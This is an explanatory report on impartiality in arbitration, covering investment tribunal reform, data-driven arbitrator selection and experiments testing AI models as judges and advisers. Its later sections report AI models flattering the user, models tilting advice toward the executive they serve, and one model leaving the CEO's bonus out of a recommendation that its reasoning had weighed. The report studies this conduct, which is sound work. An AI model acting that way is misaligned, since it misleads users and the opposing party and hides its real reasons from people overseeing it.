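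Giving up party appointment may also make decisions harder to enforce. Courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Some delegations doubted that a permanent tribunal's decisions would qualify, partly because its judges would be selected differently from arbitrators. If they didn't, a state outside the new treaty might have no duty to enforce them. The group agreed to soften a clause stating that such decisions "shall be treated" as arbitral awards, since the treaty can't bind states that haven't joined it.

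The decision to write two treaties leaves room for party appointment to survive. A state could join only the appellate tribunal and keep letting each side name arbitrators, with permanent judges reviewing their awards. That might suit China and Russia, which are both open to some form of appeal. Users of arbitration may like it less, since most respondents to White & Case's *2015 International Arbitration Survey*, conducted with Queen Mary, opposed appeals on the merits in both commercial and investment cases.

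As of October 2026, the drafts have not been settled. The states in the working group have discussed them on the understanding that taking part does not commit them to joining. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) reports that UNCITRAL's annual session in the summer approved a center to advise poorer states and a set of procedural rules for investment cases, but left the two tribunals for the coming year. Nearly 250 delegates and experts met in Vietnam for three days in September to discuss the tribunals and how to calculate damages, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam hosts UNCITRAL Working Group III intersessional meeting for first time*. The working group is due to return to the draft treaties in January 2027 and hopes to finish them in March.

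In *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow*, IISD warns that the reforms may lack ambition and expects tribunals formed for each case to remain the default unless there is meaningful progress. Even if the drafters meet their deadline, states would still have to ratify the treaties and apply them to their existing investment agreements.

### The record so far

Very little evidence exists on whether such bodies decide more neutrally. The CETA tribunal has no cases because its provisions aren't in force. The World Trade Organization has an interim appeals system because its permanent Appellate Body stopped functioning in 2019. The interim system's arbitrators come from a standing pool, and the disputing governments don't each name one. According to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, 61 members have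 joined and the system has resolved two appeals.

Two appeals are too few to reveal a bias of any realistic size. The organization's director-general said the number of appeals shouldn't be the measure of success. She pointed to the members' commitment to accept a binding resolution, which is a sign that governments trust the system enough to join it.

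## Choosing arbitrators and AI models by how they have decided

Parties to most arbitrations will keep choosing arbitrators, largely by how the candidates have decided before, whatever governments agree on for investment disputes. A business that wants an AI model to settle disputes can choose one the same way, with far better data, because it can first run each model on old cases.

### What an arbitrator's record shows

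In *Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI*, Esnou (2025) reports how practitioners on a panel in New York described choosing an arbitrator. A party's lawyers start with a broad pool of candidates and narrow it based on the needs of the case and the opinions of people who know the candidates. They then research the remaining candidates and check for conflicts of interest. They can learn more in treaty cases, where more awards are public. The panelists said a party looks for someone who will be sensitive to the merits of its position and able to advance it persuasively in deliberations. That sounds a lot like an advocate, although few respondents to the BLP survey said parties want one.

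Data services now help parties research how arbitrators have decided. Jus Mundi, a legal research company, runs a directory called Jus Connect, which uses AI to extract information from available awards and from court proceedings to enforce them. Ahmed (2025) writes in *How to Build a Data-Backed Arbitrator Shortlist* that it covers more than 68,000 arbitrators, lawyers, experts and tribunal secretaries. A user can look up how an arbitrator has ruled on similar issues, whether he tends to be generous with damages, and whether one type of party keeps appointing him. Ahmed is Jus Mundi's marketing manager and reports no test of how well these patterns predict the next award. At the end of 2025 the company was also developing a tool to recommend candidates for a particular case. Another company, ArbiLex, promised to use probabilistic models to help clients choose tribunals, according to Legal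 Funding Journal's *Launch of ArbiLex Brings AI and Predictive Analytics to International Arbitration*.

All these services lack most of the evidence because the great majority of awards are confidential. Arbitrator Intelligence, the company Rogers founded, tried to make up for this by collecting reports from people who had appeared before an arbitrator. It closed in 2024 for financial and commercial reasons. The company complained in its farewell post, *Arbitrator Intelligence is Dead! Long Live arbitrator intelligence!*, published by Wolters Kluwer, that parties still rely on gossip and that many law firms sell their private knowledge of how arbitrators have decided.

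A handful of public awards supports only weak conclusions about an arbitrator's leanings. Suppose investors won five of the six published investment cases in which an arbitrator sat. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for how often investors win before him would run from 36% to nearly 100%, so he may have no leaning. Now suppose 50 arbitrators have six published awards each and every case was a coin toss. On average, five or six of these arbitrators would have at least five investor wins, and a service that ranked all 50 by investor wins would put them at the top. Real cases aren't a random sample, and two other arbitrators helped to decide each one.

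Records are more informative where the same people decide many public cases. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes between American customers and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator gives both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side may strike out a limited number. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

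Industry-friendly arbitrators had a 50% better chance of selection than customer-friendly ones, because firms were better than customers at striking the candidates they didn't want. If both sides had known the candidates equally well, each would have struck those who favored its opponent, and neither leaning would have improved an arbitrator's chances. The firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialized in arbitration.

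Egan and colleagues also modeled how arbitrators respond when they earn a fee only if the parties choose them. They estimate that selecting arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase would come from removing the firms' advantage in choosing arbitrators, and the other 40% from arbitrators no longer slanting their awards toward the industry to avoid being struck. The 40% share measures something like the reappointment incentive, although it depends on the model's assumptions. If both sides were well informed, the same competition would reward moderate arbitrators. Unilateral appointment doesn't reward moderation in this way, because the shipping line can't strike the shipyard's choice merely for leaning toward the yard.

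### The most favorable of ten

An example shows how large a selection effect can be when every candidate is sincere and has no tie to either party. Suppose the yard is claiming $120 million and its lawyers have a list of ten such candidates. Assume that arbitrators like these would award half the claim, $60 million, on average, and that their opinions follow a bell curve with the spread Egan and colleagues found, 14% of the sum claimed, or $16.8 million here. Commercial arbitrators may differ by more or less than that.

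If the yard draws a name at random, it can expect an appointee who favors $60 million. If it knows all ten opinions and picks the most generous, it can expect someone about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, who favors $86 million. If the line picks the least generous of ten, it can expect someone who favors $34 million. The two appointees are $52 million apart. An experiment on the affiliation effect would show nothing wrong with either, and neither would be easy to challenge.

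Real lawyers know less than this. If the records they read have a correlation of 0.5 with what the candidates would award, the tilt halves and the yard's appointee favors an award of $73 million. With records of the same quality on 100 candidates, the figure rises to $81 million, still less than with perfect knowledge of ten candidates. A data service therefore helps more by learning more about each arbitrator than by adding names.

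Arbitrator Intelligence wanted all parties to have equal access to information about how arbitrators have decided. Equal access would stop the side with better contacts from choosing better, so the tribunal as a whole would be better balanced. But it would also help each side find a more one-sided appointee, which would make the two appointees less neutral.

### Ninety-nine customer claims

A company that wants AI to decide disputes also has several models to choose from. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a 2026 experiment by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros, a service that sends disputes to randomly selected panels of volunteer jurors. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kleros for some customer claims about unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges.

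The researchers gave 99 of these claims to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each model got the same instructions, including the decision rules the human jurors had followed.

| Model | Decisions for the customer | Decisions for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results. The two versions of Opus agreed in 88 cases. Of the 11 decisions that changed with the newer version, ten switched from favoring the customer to favoring Lemon, and one switched the other way.

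If the two versions had the same leaning and differed only at random, each of the 11 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 12 have at most one head and 12 have at most one tail. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as ten to one is therefore 24 in 2,048, or about 1.2%.

The gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 is also unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT decided for the customer in three cases and Opus 4.7 in 14, but the researchers don't report whether any of those cases were the same. If none were, the two models disagreed in 17 cases, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to three would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Any overlap would make that probability smaller.

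The researchers found a consistent cause in the reasoning of the changed cases. Opus 4.8 required customers to prove their claims from the documents in the file, and it read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favor. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and decided for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defense was weak but decided that the customer had not proved a failure by Lemon, because a data breach at another company was a more likely explanation.

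This looks like a predisposition of Costa's kind. Applying the burden of proof strictly is a respectable legal approach, and it hurt Lemon in the one case that moved toward the customer. But Lemon is the defendant in all of these claims, so a general preference for defendants helps it repeatedly. Nothing suggests that Lemon has used AI instead of jurors, but if it did and chose Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7, it would win about 900 more of every 10,000 similar claims.

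The experiment has serious limits. All the claims came from one company, and nobody has established the right answers, so a model closer to the jurors isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers don't report running the same version twice, which would have shown how often its decisions change by chance. They also have a commercial interest, because Kleros sells decisions by panels of people and gains if companies distrust a single AI model. Ast is the founder and chief executive of Kleros, George is its research director, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They have, however, published the data.

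### How verdicts vary with the model and the wording

Other studies have also found large differences between models. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on written rules for judging customer-support conversations in Korean. In 36 cases where the customer only hinted at a situation that the rules treated as an exception, models followed the literal reading in 43% to 92% of verdicts, depending on the model. Asking the same model again changed the verdict much less often than switching models did, so most of the disagreement came from stable differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also followed the literal reading more often when the rules were in Korean (78% of verdicts) than when they were in English (65%).

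*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports the advice five models gave on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other side could get full compensation. GPT-5 recommended a breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, so these figures may not predict how they would judge a dispute after the breach. Outside law, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that whether an AI judge rated texts too high or too low depended mainly on the choice of model.

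A model can also contradict itself. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 American appeals that had divided the judges. They put each one 20 times to three models from 2024, in identical words and with settings meant to minimize randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently.

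Newer models are still sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 configurations of AI models 15 divisive appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest rate, and in 58% for a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the highest.

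They also used AI models as advocates and assigned them to the two sides at random. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged. Some of this effect is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments, but it also gives the party that can afford the better advocate an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

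The phrasing of a question can matter as much as the order of the arguments. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, rewording each question without changing its content. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, the model gave both possible answers, depending on the wording.

However, some experiments have found AI more consistent than people. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions, and found that the models' answers varied far less than the humans'. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice.

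Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment on American federal judges with GPT-4o, using a simulated war crimes appeal. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. The human judges had been influenced by sympathy at the margins, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

These findings may be compatible. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, like Suttle and Lillis, deliberately chose cases in which judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. A model can be inconsistent in such cases even if it answers consistently when its instructions determine the result. A party can't gain much from inconsistent answers, which may go either way, but it can gain from a stable leaning. It can also gain from writing the instructions, since changing them in Katz and Zamir's experiments replaced one standard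 of judgment with another.

### Trying out the judge

The yard's lawyer is not allowed to ask Costa how she would read the bad-weather clause, but he could ask an AI model. He could give ten models the contract and both sides' likely arguments, run each model 20 times, and propose the one that decided for the yard most often.

If each of the ten models independently had a 30% chance of favoring the yard, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. The yard's chance would be lower in practice because real models are less independent. The three that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers. Even so, the yard would come close to choosing the verdict, which it could not do by researching a human arbitrator.

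The line can run the same test before it agrees to the yard's proposal. It can also swap the companies' places and leave the arguments unchanged, as in the thought experiment that distinguished Brandt from Costa. Anyone can try that swap hundreds of times on a model, which is impossible with a human arbitrator who already knows the case. An arbitrator may have six public awards, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 10,000 answers from each of the main models they tested. If two companies have equal access to a model, they can know its leanings much better than they could know Costa's.

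Lemon's customers don't have that kind of access. A company writing an arbitration clause can test the models on every claim it has ever received, though not on future disputes. A customer opening an account has no such collection of past claims. Egan and colleagues found the same disadvantage among brokerage customers, and AI could make it worse.

A test also applies only to the version tested. A customer group that had approved Opus 4.7 after seeing its 14 decisions for customers would have been disappointed by the next version. Even within the same version, Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that changing the order of the arguments could change who wins.

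### Letting AI pick the arbitrators

*Don't rage against the machine*, an essay responding to Paulsson's lecture on moral hazard, proposes that an AI system, rather than the parties, select human arbitrators, with some input from both sides. It predicts that appointments would be more diverse and based on merit. It also argues that arbitrators would no longer have a reason to favor compromise awards or to write dissents that advertise their leanings to future clients.

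In the shipyard example, a system that ignored the candidates' leanings would pick arbitrators who favored $60 million on average, while the yard's own choice would favor $86 million. A lottery among qualified people would have the same effect. AI can improve on a lottery by better matching the arbitrator's expertise, languages and availability to the case, but somebody has to decide which qualities to include and how much weight to give each one.

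Feng and Shen (2025), in *Selecting arbitrators by AI*, support the idea but warn that an institution, a designer or an owner could manipulate a system whose workings the parties can't see. If the system chose badly, it would be unclear who was responsible. A party that distrusts the appointing institution has little reason to trust its software. Feng and Shen also write of AI's "inherent impartiality," which is hard to reconcile with their warnings or with the Lemon results.

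Institutions already use software to help choose arbitrators. Esnou reports that the AAA's international division has a system that scans arbitrators' resumes for expertise, monitors their caseloads and checks for conflicts. A search for "energy" also finds terms such as "oil and gas," so arbitrators have a reason to write detailed resumes with the software in mind. Esnou warns that AI could reinforce repeat appointments if the data favor people with the most visible records.

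*Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing on AI-assisted selection that JAMS, an American arbitration provider, and Jus Mundi staged in 2026. Maria Lucia Echandia, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, objected that parties consent to arbitration because they choose who decides. She argued that an algorithm that corrects their preferences may serve the institution's goals instead of theirs. Sarah Reynolds, an arbitrator, doubted that data could capture temperament or the courage to speak up in a divided tribunal. Enrique Molina of White & Case asked who would answer for an appointment that the losing party later challenged.

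The mock tribunal concluded that a named person must make the final appointment and be able to override the software. It worried that people might otherwise just approve whatever the software suggested. Both organizers have a stake in this conclusion, because JAMS provides arbitrators and Jus Mundi sells data to the people who choose them.

Robert Mahari of Stanford, who argued for AI assistance, wanted proof that these systems improve on existing practice, because software trained on past appointments could repeat old patterns and make them look objective. An institution could check part of this fairly easily by giving its software the same dispute twice, with the claimant's and respondent's identities exchanged, and seeing whether the recommended arbitrators changed.

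## Tests of AI assistants that serve one side of a dispute

Swapping the parties' identities can also show whether an AI assistant favors the party it serves. Suppose the shipyard's manager describes the late ship to a chatbot and asks who is right. Or suppose the yard is an operator, a business that deploys an AI model in its own product. It pays for an assistant on its website, promises customers a fair assessment of their complaints, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that customers usually can't see. In both cases only one side has a tie to the assistant, much as a party has to the arbitrator it appointed. An assistant that openly argues for its user doesn't need this test, because nobody expects it to be neutral.

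### The swap gap

To adapt Puig and Strezhnev's test of the affiliation effect to an assistant, a researcher can present the same facts twice, once with party A as the user and once with party B:

swap gap = (chance of finding for A when A is the user) − (chance of finding for A when B is the user)

The same subtraction works for a party that writes the system prompt or pays for the assistant. The table gives invented results for three assistants that each judge the late-ship dispute 100 times for each company.

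| Assistant | Findings for the yard when the yard is the user | Findings for the yard when the line is the user | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors its user | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Favors the yard | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Leans against its user | 45 | 60 | −15 |

The assistant that favors the yard has a predisposition, like Costa's reading of bad-weather clauses, and the swap gap doesn't detect it. Because of sampling error, a gap of 30 points measured over 100 runs each way has a 95% interval from about 17 to 43. All these runs concern a single dispute, so a general claim about an assistant would need many.

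Researchers have run similar tests on AI models that compare texts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measured how far verdicts shifted when two texts swapped labels and nothing else changed. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16% toward whichever text was labeled "new," and Gemini's by 4%. A label alone can therefore influence a model's verdict, but a label about a text's age doesn't tie the model to either side.

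### Both sides of the same quarrel

Most of the evidence on disputes concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used posts from "Am I the Asshole," a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose narrators the forum had cleared and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's viewpoint. They then showed the two versions separately to 11 models, which could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault.

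On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. The tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the 11 models tested.

A swap gap equals the share of quarrels in which a model clears both narrators minus the share in which it blames both, so the 48%, which covers only the first share, isn't itself a swap gap. Suppose that Ann and Ben each describe the same 100 quarrels, and that blaming one of them counts as finding for the other. A model clears both in 48 quarrels, blames both in 10, finds for Ann in 30 whoever the user is, and finds for Ben in the other 12. It finds for Ann 78 times when she is the user (48 + 30) and 40 times when Ben is (30 + 10). The swap gap is 38 points, the same as 48 minus 10.

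Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both narrators 25% of the time and blame both 25% of the time, for a gap of zero. The 15% and 22% rates therefore don't by themselves establish that those models favored the user. Llama-3-8B's rate does, because its gap would be 36 points even if it blamed both narrators in all the remaining quarrels.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models in April and May 2026, with 1,000 pairs of posts. They compared each company's consumer app with its API, which businesses use to build a model into their own products. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

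| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

DeepSeek must have had a swap gap of at least 64 points through its API. The other rates are compatible with no gap, but only if the models blamed both narrators as often as they cleared both, and Klem and Peters don't report whether they did. Three of the models cleared both narrators more often in their apps than through their APIs. Hidden instructions that make an app warmer might explain this, but the researchers couldn't isolate the cause. All four models now have successors, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on May 5, while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers.

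A model that seldom clears both narrators may also fail to treat them neutrally in a longer answer. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 seldom cleared both, but accepted both narrators' framing of the quarrel in 81% of the pairs. That figure may be too high, because GPT-4o did the scoring. When two people checked 100 replies for Klem and Peters, one judged that 31% accepted the user's framing and the other judged that 36% did, while GPT-4o's scoring gave 53%. The verdicts don't have this problem, because counting them takes no judgment.

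### What a one-sided account hides

The swap gap requires the facts to be held fixed, but these tests let each narrator choose what to mention. An honest adviser who judges Ann's story and Ben's separately might therefore clear them both. Ex parte contact with an arbitrator raises the same problem. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would clear only one side, but the forum never voted on the rewritten posts.

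*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project by Wang, found that the rewriting also removed important details from 52% of the posts. When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. A narrator who leaves out his own worst act is easier to clear, so part of the original result came from GPT-4o's editing. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, cleared both narrators 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

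Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. This tests something close to blind appointment. The rate at which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 68% to 64% and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The rates should have dropped much further if the models had cleared people mainly because they were the ones asking. The slant of the stories probably explains more of the verdicts than the user's identity does.

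The tone of the longer replies changed far more. GPT-4o offered emotional support to both narrators in 69% of the pairs before the rewriting and in 29% after it. Hiding who is asking can therefore remove much of the flattery without changing the verdict much.

### What agreement does to the user

An assistant that sides with its user can also make the dispute harder to settle. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model that the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not.

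Afterward, participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table compares those who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with friendly or machine-like replies | 62% higher | 28% lower |
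| Imagined quarrel, with replies presented as coming from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the 10% reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale. No group went without advice, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more conciliatory. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether they later apologized.

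Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect of sycophancy, but the effect was stronger on participants who considered the adviser objective. The researchers did not assign that opinion at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, an assistant that claims to be fair could do more harm by taking its user's side than one that admits to being on that side.

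In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain why users were less willing to make amends. In a dispute, the user of such a model would hear little of the case they will have to answer.

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both of the preprint's experiments. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers therefore have an incentive something like an arbitrator's interest in being reappointed, because users can choose another assistant next time. The data used to train models may also encourage sycophancy. In one comparison that *ELEPHANT* reports, the replies people preferred offered the user emotional support 38% of the time, compared with 33% for those they rejected.

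### Whom the model reports to

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) kept the facts of a decision fixed and changed whom the model worked for. Eight models advised an imaginary company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short of that target in half the trials, so a cut could secure the bonus, and $40,000 above it in the other half. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version also included an instruction to be objective.

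With the bonus at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, and models that reported to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points, roughly equivalent to a swap gap, is small, and chance would produce a difference at least that large in the chief executive's favor about 6.5% of the time. The models did not change their advice when the decision was about equipment spending that couldn't affect the bonus.

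So and Imas got a clearer result from four models that always reported to the chief executive. The chance of securing a bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value a cut would sacrifice. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor was 7.8 points. That figure excludes DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas dropped after its results ran strongly the other way. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap arose because models reporting to the auditor became warier of cuts when the bonus was at stake, while those working for the chief executive barely changed their advice.

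In one trial, a model calculated in its written reasoning that a cut would earn the chief executive his bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended that he make the cut, citing the loss of the lead chemist and better short-term returns elsewhere, but not mentioning the bonus. According to So and Imas, this doesn't prove concealment, since a short recommendation leaves out a lot. But someone who read only the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect that the bonus had played any part.

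Three of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o4-mini, did not recommend larger cuts when their boss's bonus was at stake. The other five did, but this proportion isn't an estimate for AI models in general, because So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests to include some that they expected to respond and some that they didn't. Most of the eight were already old when So and Imas ran the main test in April 2026.

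The experiment is also only a partial model of a dispute. The chief executive's interest conflicted with the company's, but nobody argued the company's side.

### Sponsors and hidden instructions

An operator can also have a model recommend a sponsor's product to a customer who wants neutral advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. This kind of remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

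This is encouraging because the user doesn't need access to the system prompt. But the user must still suspect a problem and know what to ask for. A comparison table also suits products better than disputes, because in a dispute somebody has to make the argument against the operator's position.

Operators may not notice the favoritism. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test a message by counting how many customers book. If the assistant steers a traveler to an unsuitable hotel that pays a higher commission, the company records a booking, just as it would for a suitable one. A company that judged its complaints assistant by the number of complaints it closed would have the same problem.

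Some developers train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that secret instructions could therefore make an assistant breach an agent's legal duty of loyalty to the user. Loyalty to the user, however, wouldn't make the assistant neutral toward the other side.

None of these experiments gave a model a dispute between two parties and a system prompt written by one of them. A researcher could run such a test on the published customer claims against Lemon, telling a model that it worked for Lemon in one run and for a customers' association in the other. If many verdicts changed between runs and nearly all the changes favored whoever the model worked for, chance would be an unlikely explanation. However, ChatGPT 5.5 already decided all but three of the claims for Lemon, so loyalty to Lemon could have changed very few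 verdicts. Claims that customers win about half the time would make a better test.

### Prompts and training that reduce the favor

Asking for the other side's case helps somewhat. On posts where the forum had blamed the user, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing at a rate 34 points above that of human commenters. When Cheng and colleagues told it to generate two opposite perspectives, the gap fell to 16 points. They warn that people with a sensitive problem may not want two opposing answers.

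Asking a model to flatter less worked badly. Given a plain instruction, it withdrew support even from users who deserved it. When also told to hold back only where appropriate, it tended to hold back in nearly every case or almost none. Training was more promising. After one kind of training on moral dilemmas, the best model cleared both sides 23% of the time, although it could answer only yes or no.

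*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were harder to persuade when they judged an argument as observers than when they answered in the first person. Having an assistant judge a dispute as an observer might therefore protect it from a user's pressure, but it could also make the assistant ignore a good argument.

So and Imas tried several additions to the system prompt. Telling four models to identify any conflict of interest before making a recommendation reduced their response to the chief executive's bonus by about 25%, which could easily have been chance. In a smaller comparison with three models, asking them to consider everyone with a stake in the company reduced it by only 3%. Naming the $250,000 bonus as a conflict and telling the model not to let it influence the recommendation worked best, reducing the response by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9.

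Only someone who knows about the conflict and has access to the system prompt can write that sentence. When the yard deploys the assistant that assesses complaints against it, the yard's staff are best placed to write it, but the yard may pay out more if they do. The shipping line can ask the assistant to set out both sides' arguments, but it can't check what the system prompt tells the assistant to do with them.

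## Rules and deployed systems for AI that claims impartiality between parties

A party that distrusts its opponent's AI assistant can ask for a system that neither side set up. The American Arbitration Association now offers one, the AI Arbitrator, which drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and sign. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced it for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Most people with a dispute instead encounter AI through an assistant on a company's website or one they use themselves.

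| | Who chooses it | Who configures it | Who pays | What the parties can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Both parties | The AAA | Each party pays to file its own claims, but the award can shift the cost | Both see the case summaries. Neither sees the analysis of the issues or the draft award. |
| Company's complaint assistant | The company | The company and the model's developer | The company | Usually only the company sees the system prompt. |
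| Personal assistant | Its user | The developer and the user | The user, if anyone | The user sees their own instructions. The opponent sees nothing. |

### The AI Arbitrator

Suppose a builder claims unpaid fees from a property owner. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its website describe what happens:

1. The builder files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree to the process. If the owner refuses, the AAA refunds the money, and a case that belongs with the AAA under the contract goes to ordinary arbitration.
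2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence. The system summarizes them, and each side checks the summary of its own material.
3. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.
4. The system writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reviews the system's account of the issues and gives it feedback on its analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

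Neither side appoints the arbitrator, so the affiliation effect cannot arise. Each side also has something close to a veto, because under the rules the AAA will remove an arbitrator if a party objects. The objection must allege bias, a lack of diligence or another legal ground for disqualification, but the rules don't require anyone to decide whether it is justified.

The system could still have a predisposition. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least In Some Cases)!* (2025). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points out that such a collection may be incomplete or selective because awards are often confidential, and that a system may repeat any tendencies in the awards. If past arbitrators usually read a payment clause in builders' favor, the system may do the same in every case, whoever files, which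 would be Costa's kind of leaning on a much larger scale.

It is hard to know how much protection the human arbitrator provides. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says that a human always decides the outcome, but under the association's rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, which could turn arbitrators into reviewers of the AI's reasoning. The parties can correct a misstated fact in the summary, but they can't point out a mistake in the legal analysis because they never see it.

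The AAA reports that the process is 20–25% faster than ordinary documents-only arbitration and at least 35% cheaper. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The most useful figures for judging neutrality would be how often human arbitrators change the draft and which side gains when they do.

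### Rehearsal by one side

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA, 2026) also announced a product for a single party, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to a dispute before anyone files it. Its launch was later set for August, for commercial as well as construction cases. One side's lawyers upload the arguments and evidence for both sides and receive a non-binding simulated decision, with no human arbitrator involved. The AAA suggests using the result to plan legal or negotiating strategy, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to use the simulator for a trial run of their submissions.

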